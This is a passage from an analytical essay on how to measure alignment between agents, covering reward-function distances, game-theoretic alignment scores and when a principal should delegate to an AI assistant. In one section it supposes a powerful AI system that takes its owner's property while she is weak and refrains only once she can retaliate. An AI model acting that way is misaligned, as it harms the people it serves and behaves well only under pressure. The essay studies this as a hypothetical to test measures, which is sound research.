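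A small EPIC distance guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large. Gleave and colleagues show that no measure of distance between reward functions can rule this out in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of what the system does, every policy earns the same reward, so even opposite reward functions produce no loss.

### A measure unique up to constant factors

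*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gets guarantees in both directions by fixing the environment in advance. As before, its measures standardise each reward function, divide the result by its size, and take the distance between the two. Standardising removes shaping and any reshuffling of rewards among an action's possible results that keeps the action's average reward the same. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

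Skalse and colleagues allow for any change of policy that the second reward function doesn't count as a loss, and ask how much the first could lose by it, as a share of the difference between its best and worst possible results. They call a distance d *sound* if this worst-case share is never more than some constant U times d, and *complete* if it is always at least some positive constant L times d. All the distances in their family are both. They then prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors: there are positive numbers ℓ and u such that, for every pair of reward functions,

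ℓ · d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ u · d₁

They describe this as "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the difference between reward functions. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a known, fixed environment.

This is the strongest uniqueness result available, and it rules out some measures. Counting reversed preferences, for example, fails because it puts two agents at distance zero when they would make different choices under uncertainty. But the result doesn't single out one of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.65. In a one-off choice between three trips, all three weightings satisfy both guarantees with suitable constants, so they agree in the theorem's sense, yet they differ on whether Ana's assistant or the rival is closer to her. Measures that agree up to constant factors give the same answer on whether two preference orderings are the same and whether a series of orderings is converging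 on hers, but they can differ on which of two different orderings is nearer.

In practice, using a distance from the family seems to matter more than which one is used. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, and measured how well each distance correlated with regret. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778. A member of their family that used the same measure of size reached 0.856, and changing the measure of size raised this to 0.873. A variant of EPIC outside the family, with other measures of size and distance, fell to 0.052. Estimating the distances in larger environments is difficult. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimates put four other reward functions in the expected order of distance from the true one, but the estimate for an equivalent reward function was about 0.90 when the real distance was 0. Skalse and colleagues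 think noise is the likely cause.

We could also use the worst-case loss itself instead of the distance, since it needs no weights. Suppose someone offers Ana's assistant swaps between lotteries over trips, and it may accept any swap that is no worse by its own values. The worst swap for Ana replaces an even chance of train or flight, worth 1.5 to her, with a certain car, worth 0. The assistant values both at 1, so it may accept. Ana would then lose 1.5 out of a possible 2, which gives the assistant a score of 0.75. The rival also scores 0.75, because it might swap a certain train for an even chance of flight or car. Listing window and aisle seats separately doesn't change either score.

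If Ana only cares about the worst case, she should use this number. But if the train is nearly always full on her line, she would do better with the rival, who would put her on a plane rather than in a car, and if the train is nearly always available, she would do better with her present assistant. Worst-case loss doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how often each situation arises.

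### The last seat

So far we have assumed that both agents' numbers refer to the same list of outcomes. Suppose one seat is left on the train, and Ana and a stranger, Ben, each want "that I get the last seat". If the outcomes are "I get it" and "the other person gets it", both assign them values of 1 and 0, so their preferences are identical and their alignment is 1. If the outcomes are "Ana gets it" and "Ben gets it", Ana assigns them 1 and 0 and Ben assigns them 0 and 1, so their preferences are opposite and their alignment is 0.

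Each description gets something right. The first explains why Ana and Ben both run for the platform, and someone studying what travellers generally want might well use it. But there is only one seat, and if we want to know whether Ana would be happy to let Ben decide who gets it, we have to use the second. Sourbut and colleagues build this in from the start by defining every player's utility function on the same set of joint outcomes. For an assistant, the distinction has practical consequences. One that copied Ana's desire word for word would want the last seat for itself. To be aligned with her, it has to want that *Ana* gets the seat, so it must first translate her desire into terms that refer to the same person whoever is using them. (This is possible only if the two have enough concepts in common, which we can't take for granted when their ontologies differ.)

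Even when both parties use the same terms, the verdict depends on which outcomes we include. If we add a derailment, which Ana and Ben both value at −9, and give all three outcomes equal weight, their alignment rises from 0 to 0.91. The higher score reflects real agreement, because two people fighting over a seat still agree about most of what could happen to a train, but that agreement doesn't help them settle who gets the seat. If we give the derailment a millionth of the weight, the score returns almost to 0.

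### Well represented and badly off

Ana and Ben now each have an assistant with exactly the same preferences as the person it works for. When seats for a busy weekend go on sale, an assistant can make one booking or flood the website with duplicates. If only one assistant floods the site, its principal gets the best seat and the other principal gets nothing. If both do, the site nearly collapses. Ana's payoff is listed first.

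| | Ben's assistant books once | Ben's assistant floods |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant books once | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 1 |
| Ana's assistant floods | 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Whatever Ben's assistant does, Ana's does better by flooding, and Ben's assistant also does better by flooding, whatever Ana's does. The only Nash equilibrium therefore gives each principal 0.05, when both could have had 0.95. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Sourbut and colleagues use to prove that even if every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal, the principals in the only equilibrium can lose a share of their possible welfare as close to 100% as we like.

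"Perfectly capable" here means that each agent, taken individually, plays a best response to the other. The agents lack a collective capability, such as a way of making a binding agreement to book once. Ana would do no better by going to the website herself, since she would have the same reasons to flood it. The lemma is therefore a poor objection to the claim that each assistant is aligned with its principal. It does show that we can't add up alignment across pairs, because a score of 1 for Ana and her assistant and another for Ben and his don't measure the relation between Ana and Ben, which causes the problem.

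A natural response is to measure the alignment of the whole group, as Sourbut and colleagues do. They compare each player with an imaginary agent whose only aim is the group's total welfare, giving more weight to players with stronger preferences. But a high score on this measure doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers each name a sum of compensation. Both receive the lower of the two sums, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. Each gains by naming a sum just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the minimum. As the number of possible sums grows, the bonus becomes trivial by comparison and the travellers' preferences become almost identical, but the share of welfare they lose in equilibrium approaches 100%.

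Alignment still helps on average. Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes and varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, but more steeply with alignment than with capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also found alignment easier than capability to estimate from a limited sample. But their method assumes that the observer can see what each outcome is worth to both principal and agent, and Ana can't see what any outcome is worth to her assistant.

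Perfect cooperation between the assistants would solve the booking problem, but it would not guarantee the best result for Ana and Ben in every case. Suppose the last seat is worth 10 to Ana and 1 to Ben, in comparable units. Ana's assistant values her getting the seat at 1, and Ben's values his getting it at 5. Both assistants rank every lottery exactly as their principals do, so both have a perfect score. If they cooperate to maximise the total of their own values, they give the seat to Ben. This result is Pareto-optimal, which means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, but the principals get a total of 1 unit instead of 10. The third requirement above therefore holds only if every agent's values are scaled from its principal's by the same factor, a condition that Sourbut and colleagues state. The alignment score for a single pair can't show whether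 this condition holds, because the fifth requirement makes the score independent of scale.

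## Alignment as one player's effect on another's payoff

A measure of how similar two agents' preferences are doesn't depend on what either agent does. An assistant that shares Ana's preferences exactly gets a perfect score even if it puts her on the wrong train. We could instead start from a payoff table and the players' choices, and ask how much good one player does the other.

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner posed a version of this as an open problem. In a common-payoff game, the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell of the payoff table, so their incentives seem fully aligned. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs add up to the same total in every cell, so one player can gain only what the other loses, and their incentives seem fully opposed. Most games fall between these two kinds. Turner asked what number should measure the players' alignment in those games, and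 what we need to know besides the payoff table to calculate it.

He also suggested that common-payoff games should get the highest score and constant-sum games the lowest, and that changing the units of one player's payoffs should not affect the score. The score should probably depend on the strategies the players follow. Each player's alignment with the other may also need its own score, since one player can help another and get nothing back.

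The first condition contradicts itself in one case. If every cell of a table holds 1 for both players, the game is both common-payoff and constant-sum, so it would need both the highest and the lowest score. This game is trivial, since no player's choice affects any payoff, but it causes problems for several of the answers.

### The best and the worst that B could have done

Turner considers the problem solved by an answer from Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher. Suppose A follows a strategy α and B follows a strategy β, and write u_A(α, β) for A's expected payoff. Now hold α fixed and work out the best and the worst that B could have done for A with any other strategy β′. B's alignment with A is

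[u_A(α, β) − min u_A(α, β′)] / [max u_A(α, β′) − min u_A(α, β′)]

where the minimum and maximum run over all of B's strategies β′. The score is 1 if B did the best possible thing for A, 0 if B did the worst, and in proportion between them.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a car for one weekend. Each uses it once and either refuels it afterwards or leaves the tank empty. Ana's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben refuels | Ben doesn't |
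|---|---|---|
| Ana refuels | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana doesn't | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the game between the two booking assistants. If both refuel, Ana gets 3, and Ben could have left her with 0, so his score is (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1. If neither does, Ana gets 1, and Ben could have given her 5, so his score is (1 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0. If Ben refuels with probability q, his score is q, whatever Ana does.

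As with the similarity measures, subtracting and then dividing cancels any change of units. Ben's own payoffs don't appear in the formula, which Turner considers an advantage.

The ratio is undefined when B can't affect A's payoff. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds. When Ana chooses this way, nothing Ben shows can change her expected payoff, so his ratio is 0/0. Kosoy's remedy is to let Ben choose after seeing Ana's choice, so that he can make her win or lose. For games in which B has no influence under any rules, Turner first proposed a score of 1, on the grounds that B can't act against A. Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined, because we could just as well call B fully opposed. That seems right,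 because we learn nothing about a stranger's attitude to Ana if he has never been able to hurt her.

A less obvious weakness is that the score depends on options B never seriously considered. Ana values the train at 2, the flight at 1 and the car at 0, so an assistant that books the car when all three are available scores 0. If it could also have sent her to the wrong continent, which she values at −98, booking the car scores 98/100, or 0.98, although the assistant has behaved no better. Likewise, a burglar who takes only the television scores highly if burning the house down counts as one of his options. We therefore have to decide what B could really have done before we can use the ratio, and we can rely on the payoff table for this only if whoever drew it up was careful.

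### Other answers on the same table

The correlation between the players' payoffs is an obvious alternative measure of alignment. Across the four cells of the car-sharing table, Ana's payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, and Ben's are 3, 5, 0 and 1, so their correlation is about −0.69. Correlation meets Turner's main conditions, because it is −1 in constant-sum games and 1 in common-payoff games (unless the payoffs never vary), and it doesn't depend on the payoffs' units. He objects that it is the same in both directions, that it stays the same however the players behave, and that it gives every cell equal weight, including cells that no sensible player would reach.

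The last objection matters in a case that someone put to Turner. Ana picks a row and Ben picks a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 0 | 5, 100 |
| Bottom | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |

Ana gets 5 from the top row whatever Ben does, so she picks it, and Ben then picks the right column for 100. Each gets their highest payoff in the table. Turner's first reaction was that this is a perfectly aligned game, provided both players take their best option. However, the correlation between their payoffs is about −0.005, as if their interests were unrelated. Weighting the cells by how often the players reach them doesn't help much, because once both have settled on a definite choice, they reach only one cell and there is no variation to correlate.

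In *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Turner look at the players' total payoff instead. Writing a for a combination of actions and uᵢ for player i's payoff, they start from two inequalities:

Σ uᵢ(a) ≤ max Σ uᵢ(a) ≤ Σ max uᵢ(a)

On the left is the total the players actually get. In the middle is the best total that any single cell offers, and on the right is the total they would get in an imaginary world where everyone had a personal favourite at the same time. If Ana and Ben both leave the tank empty, the three numbers are 2, 6 and 10. They lose 4 by failing to coordinate on the best cell, and another 4 because no cell can give each of them 5. Stavrianos and Turner call the first inequality the coordination inequality and the second the alignment inequality, and they use the second shortfall, with a minus sign, as a measure of alignment:

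α = max Σ uᵢ(a) − Σ max uᵢ(a)

For the car-sharing table, α is 6 − 10 = −4. In a common-payoff game α is 0, so any loss comes from a failure to coordinate. In a constant-sum game every cell has the same total, so players can't fail to coordinate and any loss comes from conflict. We can therefore separate the two causes of a bad result. When Ana went to the airport and her assistant booked a car, they got −1 each, a total of −2. The best cell had a total of 1, and their highest individual payoffs added up to 2, so they lost 3 of the 4 points by failing to coordinate and 1 because they wanted different trips.

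α depends on the units of the payoffs. If we multiply Ana's payoffs in the car-sharing game by ten, her preferences stay the same, but the best total becomes 50, the favourites add up to 55, and α goes from −4 to −5. The cell with the best total also changes, from the one where both refuel to the one where only Ben does. Adding payoffs makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both players. Stavrianos and Turner calculate an α of −2 both for matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, and for their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they partly coincide. They attribute the match to the arbitrary sizes of the payoffs in their examples. They don't claim that α is the one true measure, and they point out that adding an implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as a lottery win, can change it drastically.

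A related proposal includes the players' conduct. It subtracts the worst total in the table from the total the players get, then divides by the difference between the sum of their favourite payoffs and that worst total. Refuelling by both gives (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, and refuelling by neither gives 0. A constant-sum game always scores 0, apart from the trivial case in which no payoff varies. The score of 0.5 for mutual refuelling can be defended, even though each player is doing all they can for the other, because neither gets a favourite outcome and the game makes it impossible for both to. Replacing the sum of the favourites with the best available total would give mutual refuelling a score of 1, but a constant-sum game would then score 0/0, because its best and worst totals are equal. This measure shares α's problem with units. If Ana's payoffs are multiplied by ten, mutual refuelling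 scores 0.56, while the cell where Ben refuels and Ana takes advantage of him scores 0.9.

Counting shared favourites avoids adding payoffs, but it is a poor measure of alignment. For each choice Ben might make, we mark the cell that is best for Ana, and for each choice Ana might make, we mark the cell that is best for Ben. We then count how many marks coincide. In the car-sharing game, half of each player's marks coincide because both players mark the cell where neither refuels, though both would prefer a different outcome. In the game with the airport and the car-hire desk, all the marks coincide, although Ana and her assistant disagree about which of the two good cells is better.

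The remaining answer concerns what a player is willing to give up for the other. Suppose Ben chooses as if he were maximising his own payoff plus w times Ana's. If w is 0, he does Ana a favour only when he loses nothing by it. If w is 1, he maximises their total payoff, and as w grows he comes closer to caring only about hers. If both refuel, Ben gives up 2 (getting 3 rather than 5) and Ana gains 3 (getting 3 rather than 0), so w must be at least 2/3. If neither refuels, Ben has declined to give up 1 so that Ana could gain 4, so w is at most 1/4. A choice therefore only limits the range of w. The limits also depend on the units in which each player's payoffs are measured, because w is an exchange rate between them.

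| Measure | Both refuel | Neither refuels | Both refuel, Ana's payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's ratio, Ben towards Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Stavrianos and Turner's α | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Share of the ideal total | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Ben's weight w on Ana's payoff | at least 2/3 | at most 1/4 | at least 1/15 |

### After you

Under Kosoy's ratio, a player in a zero-sum game can be perfectly aligned with the opponent, which looks absurd at first. Suppose Ana and Ben are again competing for the last seat on the train, and each can rush for it or hang back. If only one rushes, that person gets the seat. Otherwise they toss a coin for it.

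| | Ben rushes | Ben hangs back |
|---|---|---|
| Ana rushes | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Ana hangs back | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

The payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting ½ from each would make the game zero-sum without changing anyone's preferences. Ana's and Ben's interests therefore conflict completely. But if Ana rushes and Ben hangs back, he has done the best he could for her and his score is 1, because the ratio measures only how his action affects her payoff.

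Turner supposed that in a zero-sum game A could be aligned with B, or B with A, but not both. Under Kosoy's formula, both can be aligned with each other. If Ana and Ben both hang back, they toss a coin for the seat and each gets ½. Either could have left the other with 0 by rushing, so each has a score of 1. They would also have tossed a coin if both had rushed, so their perfect alignment gains them nothing, because the total payoff in a constant-sum game is fixed.

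The reverse also happens. In a common-payoff game where both players get 1 for choosing the same option and 0 otherwise, a player who chooses a different option from the other scores 0, even if it was a mistake. So the ratio doesn't reproduce the two extremes Turner started from unless we add an assumption about how B plays.

One-way alignment is easier to handle. If Ana refuels and Ben doesn't, Ana gets 0 when Ben could have given her 3, so Ben's score is 0. Ben gets 5 when Ana could have left him with 1, so Ana's score is 1. Correlation, α and the share of the ideal total each give one number for the pair, so none of them can show that Ana is looking after Ben but he isn't looking after her. This is a serious omission for a principal and an agent, because the principal wants to know whether the agent serves her, which is a separate question from whether she serves the agent.

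### Whether an outcome can be aligned

One objection to Kosoy's answer is that it applies the word "aligned" to the wrong kind of thing. An outcome can be good or bad for Ana, and an action can be kind or unkind, but the things we call aligned are agents or incentives. When we call an AI system aligned with us, we expect it to act in ways that suit us over a wide range of situations, not just once.

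We can meet part of this objection by making the game bigger. If the game is everything the system will ever do, and its strategy is its entire program, then a ratio near 1 covers the whole range of situations. The ratio compares what the system does with what it could have done, so I don't think the critic is right to reply that a high ratio now means only that the system's behaviour will have high expected utility for us, which we could have said without a formula. Ana may have an excellent year because the trains run on time and her assistant never gets the chance to do much harm. Her expected utility would then be high with almost any assistant, and the ratio separates the assistant's contribution from her luck.

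The other part of the objection is about incentives. Kosoy's formula can handle it if we assume, as Kosoy also suggests, that B plays a best response to A. We then score what B would do out of self-interest. B's best response is also best for A in a common-payoff game, which gives a score of 1, and worst for A in a constant-sum game, which gives a score of 0. This version therefore recovers both of Turner's extremes, as long as B can affect A's payoff.

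This measure rarely gives scores between the extremes in two-by-two tables, where Turner specifically asked for them. B has only two actions in such a table, and against a given strategy of A's, one is the best B can do for A and the other is the worst. Unless B is indifferent between them, B's best response is one of the two, so the score is either 1 or 0. The car-sharing game scores 0 however Ana plays, the same as a game of pure conflict, although Ana and Ben both prefer a weekend with two refuellings to one with none.

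Some games do produce a mixture if we vary A's strategy. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, and half a stag is worth more than a hare. If A goes after the stag, B's best response is to join A, and B scores 1. If A goes after a hare, B can't affect A's payoff, and the score is undefined. We could average over A's possible strategies, leaving out the undefined cases, but we would have to decide how likely each strategy is, which is the same weighting problem we had with the similarity measures.

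Another proposal also focuses on incentives but uses only the order of B's options. It compares how they rank for A with how they rank for B, assuming in both cases that A responds in whatever way is best for A. In the car-sharing game, Ana will leave the tank empty whatever Ben does. She would rather he refuelled, which gives her 5 instead of 1, while he would rather not, which gives him 1 instead of 0. The rankings are opposite, so Ben counts as fully misaligned with Ana. B's alignment with A can differ from A's alignment with B, because the second is calculated from A's options.

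### When Ana becomes powerful

The ranking proposal included a puzzle about measures that depend on players' actual choices. Suppose Ana builds an AI system more powerful than she is, and each can take some of the other's property. If the system takes hers, it gains 2 and she loses 10. If she tries to take its property, it retaliates and she loses 100. So she leaves its property alone, the system takes hers, and it scores 0 on Kosoy's ratio.

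Ana then becomes as powerful as the system. Taking its property would now give her 2 and cost it 10.

| | System refrains | System takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refrains | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| Ana takes | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player expects the other to reason in the same way and so make the same choice, both refrain, since 0 is better than −8. The system's score rises from 0 to 1, although only Ana's power has changed and the system cares about her no more than before.

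Correlation moves in the opposite direction, falling from about −0.10 to −0.38, and α falls from −2 to −4, because the two now have more to fight over. So the system has become perfectly aligned with Ana according to one family of measures and less aligned with her according to another. The rankings stay opposite, and Kosoy's ratio stays at 0 if we score the system's best response rather than what it actually does. This is because in both situations Ana would rather the system refrained, but the system would get a higher payoff by taking, given her best response.

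I don't think this refutes Kosoy's ratio. The system does treat Ana better than it did, and 1 correctly describes how it behaves towards her now that she is strong. The score would mislead her only if she took it as a sign that she could safely become weak again. That depends on the system's motives, and even the weight w has to be interpreted carefully as a measure of those. The system gives up 2 and saves Ana 10, so if we read its restraint as generosity, w is at least 1/5. Earlier, when she could do nothing to it, it took 2 even though she lost 10, so w was at most 1/5. The earlier case is better evidence because the system had nothing to hope for or fear from her. Similar cases would help us infer motives from conduct, but it may be unwise to arrange them with a powerful AI system.

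### What the numbers in the table stand for

A more radical objection is that a separate measure of conduct would add nothing to the payoff table. In standard game theory the payoffs are utilities, which already include whatever a player cares about. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport gave the example of a man who plays checkers with a child and would rather lose, so losing should get the higher payoff. By the same reasoning, if Ben refuels the car for Ana's sake, the table was wrong to give him 5 for leaving her with an empty tank. He wouldn't refuel if he really had the payoffs in the table, so if he does refuel, he is playing a different game. All the information about alignment is then in the table, and something like correlation should extract it.

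Turner replied that a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if its payoffs satisfy certain inequalities, regardless of how the players choose. People can have preferences and act on them badly by mistake, but it's harder to accept that someone has a preference if he reliably does the opposite. If Ben always leaves the last seat for Ana, we should probably stop saying that he wants it for himself. I think the critics are right about this, so "perfect alignment in a zero-sum game" describes either an odd lapse or a payoff table with the wrong numbers.

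But this objection concerns only Ben's payoffs, which Kosoy's ratio doesn't use. To calculate the ratio, we need to know what each outcome is worth to Ana and what Ben could have done, and we can know both without knowing Ben's payoffs. The objection is stronger if we also assume that Ben plays a best response, because then we do need his payoffs.

We can also separate the table from the motives by treating its numbers as money and letting each player's utility depend on how much money both of them get. Suppose Ana cares only about her own money, while Ben cares about hers as much as his own. In the car-sharing game, his utilities are then the totals 6, 5, 5 and 2, and refuelling is his best choice whatever Ana does. The correlation between her utilities and his is about 0.39, compared with −0.69 between their money payoffs. Both figures are correct, but the lower one describes only how the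 game pays them, while the higher one also reflects Ben's concern for Ana's money. A payoff table is ambiguous unless it is clear whether its numbers are money or utilities.

### Reading the measures together

Kosoy's ratio measures actions when it is applied to what B actually did. The share of the ideal total measures the actions of a pair, if their payoffs are in comparable units. The ratio for B's best response and the comparison of rankings measure incentives, and so do correlation and α if the payoffs leave out concern for the other player. Only the weight w is meant to measure motives directly, but a correlation between full utilities also reflects them. An agent can do well on one kind of measure and badly on another. The devoted assistant, which booked a flight because of an old travel profile, scores 0.5 on Kosoy's ratio because Ana valued the flight halfway between the train and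 the car, although there was nothing wrong with its motives.

We learn more when the measures disagree. If Ben fills the tank for Ana, his action scores 1. If he had been paid to refuel, she would learn very little about him from this, just as she learns little about the paid assistant's motives from its train bookings. But the table gave him a reason to leave the tank empty, so either he cares about Ana, he made a mistake, or he has an incentive missing from the table, such as wanting to borrow the car next weekend.

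## Alignment as a reason to delegate

Ana has to decide whether to let her assistant book her travel, and she may not need a number for how aligned it is with her. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should delegate a decision like this to an agent. They argue that the agent need not share the principal's values, since people regularly delegate to agents who don't share theirs. Investors use advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. People also delegate without knowing exactly what the agent wants or how good it is, whereas the classic economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias.

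In their framework, the answer depends on three properties of the agent. *Accuracy* is how reliable its beliefs are, *value alignment* is how closely its objectives match the principal's, and *reach* is the range of options and problems it can get to. For example, an assistant with an account at a travel wholesaler has more reach than Ana with her credit card.

Delegation also gives the agent room to choose. *Aligned with Whom?* points out that it works only if the agent has enough discretion as well as enough alignment. If Ana dictates every booking, she risks little from what the assistant wants, but she gains nothing from what it knows. (Models in which the agent leaves decisions to the principal reverse this arrangement.)

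### Power of attorney

Suppose first that the agent shares Ana's values and faces the same choices as she does, so that only their beliefs differ. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare relying on an expert to giving someone power of attorney. They say that a principal *values* an expert if, in every possible decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's beliefs settle the choice as by picking any option herself. If E_π is her expectation and S is whatever the expert would choose, then for every option O in every problem

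E_π[S] ≥ E_π[O]

Herrmann and colleagues call this universal delegation. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on beliefs alone, *total trust*. If Ana learns that the agent's estimate of some quantity X is at least t, her own estimate must become at least t, whatever X and t are:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here E(X), without the subscript, is the agent's estimate, which Ana doesn't have to copy. If she learns that the assistant expects at least 20 free seats, she may come to expect 30, but not 15.

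An example where trust fails shows why universal delegation requires total trust. Suppose the assistant's estimate of X will be either 10 or 5, and if Ana learned that it was 10, her own estimate would be only 8. If the choice is between X and a sure 9, the assistant takes X when its estimate is 10, which Ana expects to bring her 8, and takes the sure 9 otherwise. She would do better to take the sure 9 herself.

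Herrmann and colleagues illustrate total trust with two possible states of the world. Let the states be that Ana's train is running and that it has been cancelled. Ana gives each a probability of 0.5. She can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so each bet is worth 0 to her. The agent's beliefs depend on which state is actual:

| | Agent's probability that the train runs | Value to agent of betting that it runs | Value to agent of betting that it doesn't |
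|---|---|---|---|
| Train is running | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Train is cancelled | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent therefore bets correctly in both states. Delegating is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 to Ana, and deciding alone is worth 0. The agent is never certain, but it always assigns the true state a higher probability than she does, and she totally trusts it.

Knowledge alone isn't enough to make an agent worth trusting. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, the agent always gives the actual state a probability of only 0.2. It loses every bet, so delegating is worth −1. Ana could profit by asking the agent what it thinks and doing the opposite, but that wouldn't be delegation.

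### When values differ

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's utility function differ from the principal's. Suppose Ana were to learn exactly what the assistant believes and wants. Their theorem states that she should be willing to delegate every problem to it if and only if, whatever she might learn, she would then agree with its ranking of acts, in the sense that it strictly prefers one act to another whenever she does. It follows that if the assistant considers one event more likely than another, Ana would have to consider it at least as likely after learning the assistant's beliefs and wants.

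The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, and there are finitely many possible states of the world.
- The agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities (*clarity*).
- For any two acts and any event, there is a third act that has the results of one if the event happens and the results of the other if it doesn't (*richness*).
- There are two outcomes, one better for the principal than the other, and for each of them there is an act that produces it in every state (*constant acts*).
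- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, the principal thinks it might choose either (*stochastic choice*).

The proof relies mainly on richness. Suppose that, with some combination of beliefs and desires, the assistant would choose b, but Ana would prefer a if she knew the assistant had them. We can then construct two new acts. When the assistant has those beliefs and desires, the first act has the result of a and the second has the result of b. In every other case, the two acts have the same result. If Ana delegates the choice between them, it can only affect her result in the case where she and the assistant disagree, and there she does worse than if she chose the first act herself. The assistant may choose well in other problems, but that can't make up for her loss in this one.

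For example, suppose the assistant whose utilities are the squares of Ana's gets private news about the waiting list for a full train. Ana thinks she has an even chance of a seat, which makes the list worth 1 to her, the same as the flight. The assistant will learn whether the chance is 90% or 10%, and will correctly choose the list in the first case and the flight in the second. Delegating this choice is worth 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4 to Ana, so she should do it. But when both of them know that the chance is 40%, the assistant joins the waiting list although she would rather fly. Universal delegation includes this case, so the assistant fails the test.

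Herrmann and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of alignment. If it is hard to qualify for broad delegation when both parties are rational and transparent, it should be even harder for opaque systems. That is plausible if the difficulty lies in finding out what a system believes and wants. But their own two-state example shows that agreement about acts isn't a minimum requirement for every agent. When the train is running, the agent gives a probability of 0.2 that it is cancelled, in which case the agent would have different beliefs. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own beliefs, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If Ana learned that the agent gave a probability of 0.8 that the train was running, she would be certain that it was. She would then accept a bet that wins 1 if the train runs and loses 5 if it doesn't, which the agent would refuse. She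 can still delegate every problem to this agent, because without learning its beliefs she would refuse the bet too.

Clarity thus partly explains why the condition is so strict. Dorst and colleagues note that even when values are the same, universal delegation to an expert who is certain of its own opinions requires the principal to adopt exactly those opinions once she learns them.

### A bet on the rain

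Few people want to delegate everything. Dorst and colleagues point out that we rely on a weather forecaster for tomorrow's weather, but not for advice on whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Herrmann and colleagues call this limited delegation *context-specific*, and use a bet on rain to show that it can require less agreement than delegating everything.

Someone will offer Ana a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She doesn't yet know the price. She gives rain a probability of 0.5, and an agent with the same values gives it either 0.6 or 0.4. Ana considers this agent badly underconfident. She believes it is certain to rain if the agent says 0.6 and certain to stay dry if the agent says 0.4. She has to decide whether to delegate before she hears the agent's probability.

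| Price of ticket | Ana decides alone | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.3 the agent always buys, and at 0.9 it never does, as Ana would. At 0.5 it buys only when rain is coming. Delegating is no worse for Ana than deciding alone at any price, so she can let the agent decide across the whole range. They still disagree, because if Ana knew that the agent's probability was 0.6, she would pay 0.9 for a ticket that the agent would refuse at that price.

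The disagreement does harm only if we widen the range of problems. Consider a ticket that costs 0.9 but is valid, and has to be paid for, only if the agent's probability is 0.6. Ana expects it to be valid half the time and always to make a profit of 0.1 when it is valid, so to her buying it is worth 0.05. When it is valid, the agent values it at 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3 and turns it down. The ticket is a bet on the agent's beliefs as well as on the rain, and richness adds problems of this kind.

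In the conference version of their paper, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) describe the rain bet as a case of epistemic disagreement. A different example shows that a narrow range can also make different *values* harmless. If Ana delegates to her usual assistant only on days when the train has seats, the assistant always books the train, and their disagreement about flight and car never matters.

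### Good enough on average

Even within a narrow range, Ana can assign a probability to each problem she might face and compare average results, so the agent doesn't have to do at least as well as she would on every problem. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it closed and get 0. If she decides alone, she opens it, which is worth 2 on average. Before deciding, the agent looks into a different box, which rules out one of the three values. But the agent values the contents of an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which.

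If the agent shared her values exactly, its extra information would raise her average to about 2.33. With the distorted values, its choices give her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues' score, which also counts missed gains as losses, leads to the same decision. If the distortions were only half a point in either direction, the agent would make the same choices as one that shared her values. Her average would again be about 2.33, so she should delegate.

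Ana could also learn from experience whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues treat repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which the principal tries both delegating and deciding herself, and gradually favours whichever gives better results. In their preliminary simulations, the principal tended towards the right policy. They acknowledge that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high, since the first bad result may be the one Ana most wanted to avoid.

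### What the agent can get to

So far both parties have faced the same problems. An agent with options that the principal lacks may face different ones, and may get into situations that she wouldn't. Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect by considering a principal and an agent who have the same beliefs and values but different boxes available. The principal gets an average of 0.67 over her three boxes. The agent has those three and two better ones, and averages 1.9. The principal should delegate, even if the agent charges her a fee of 1.

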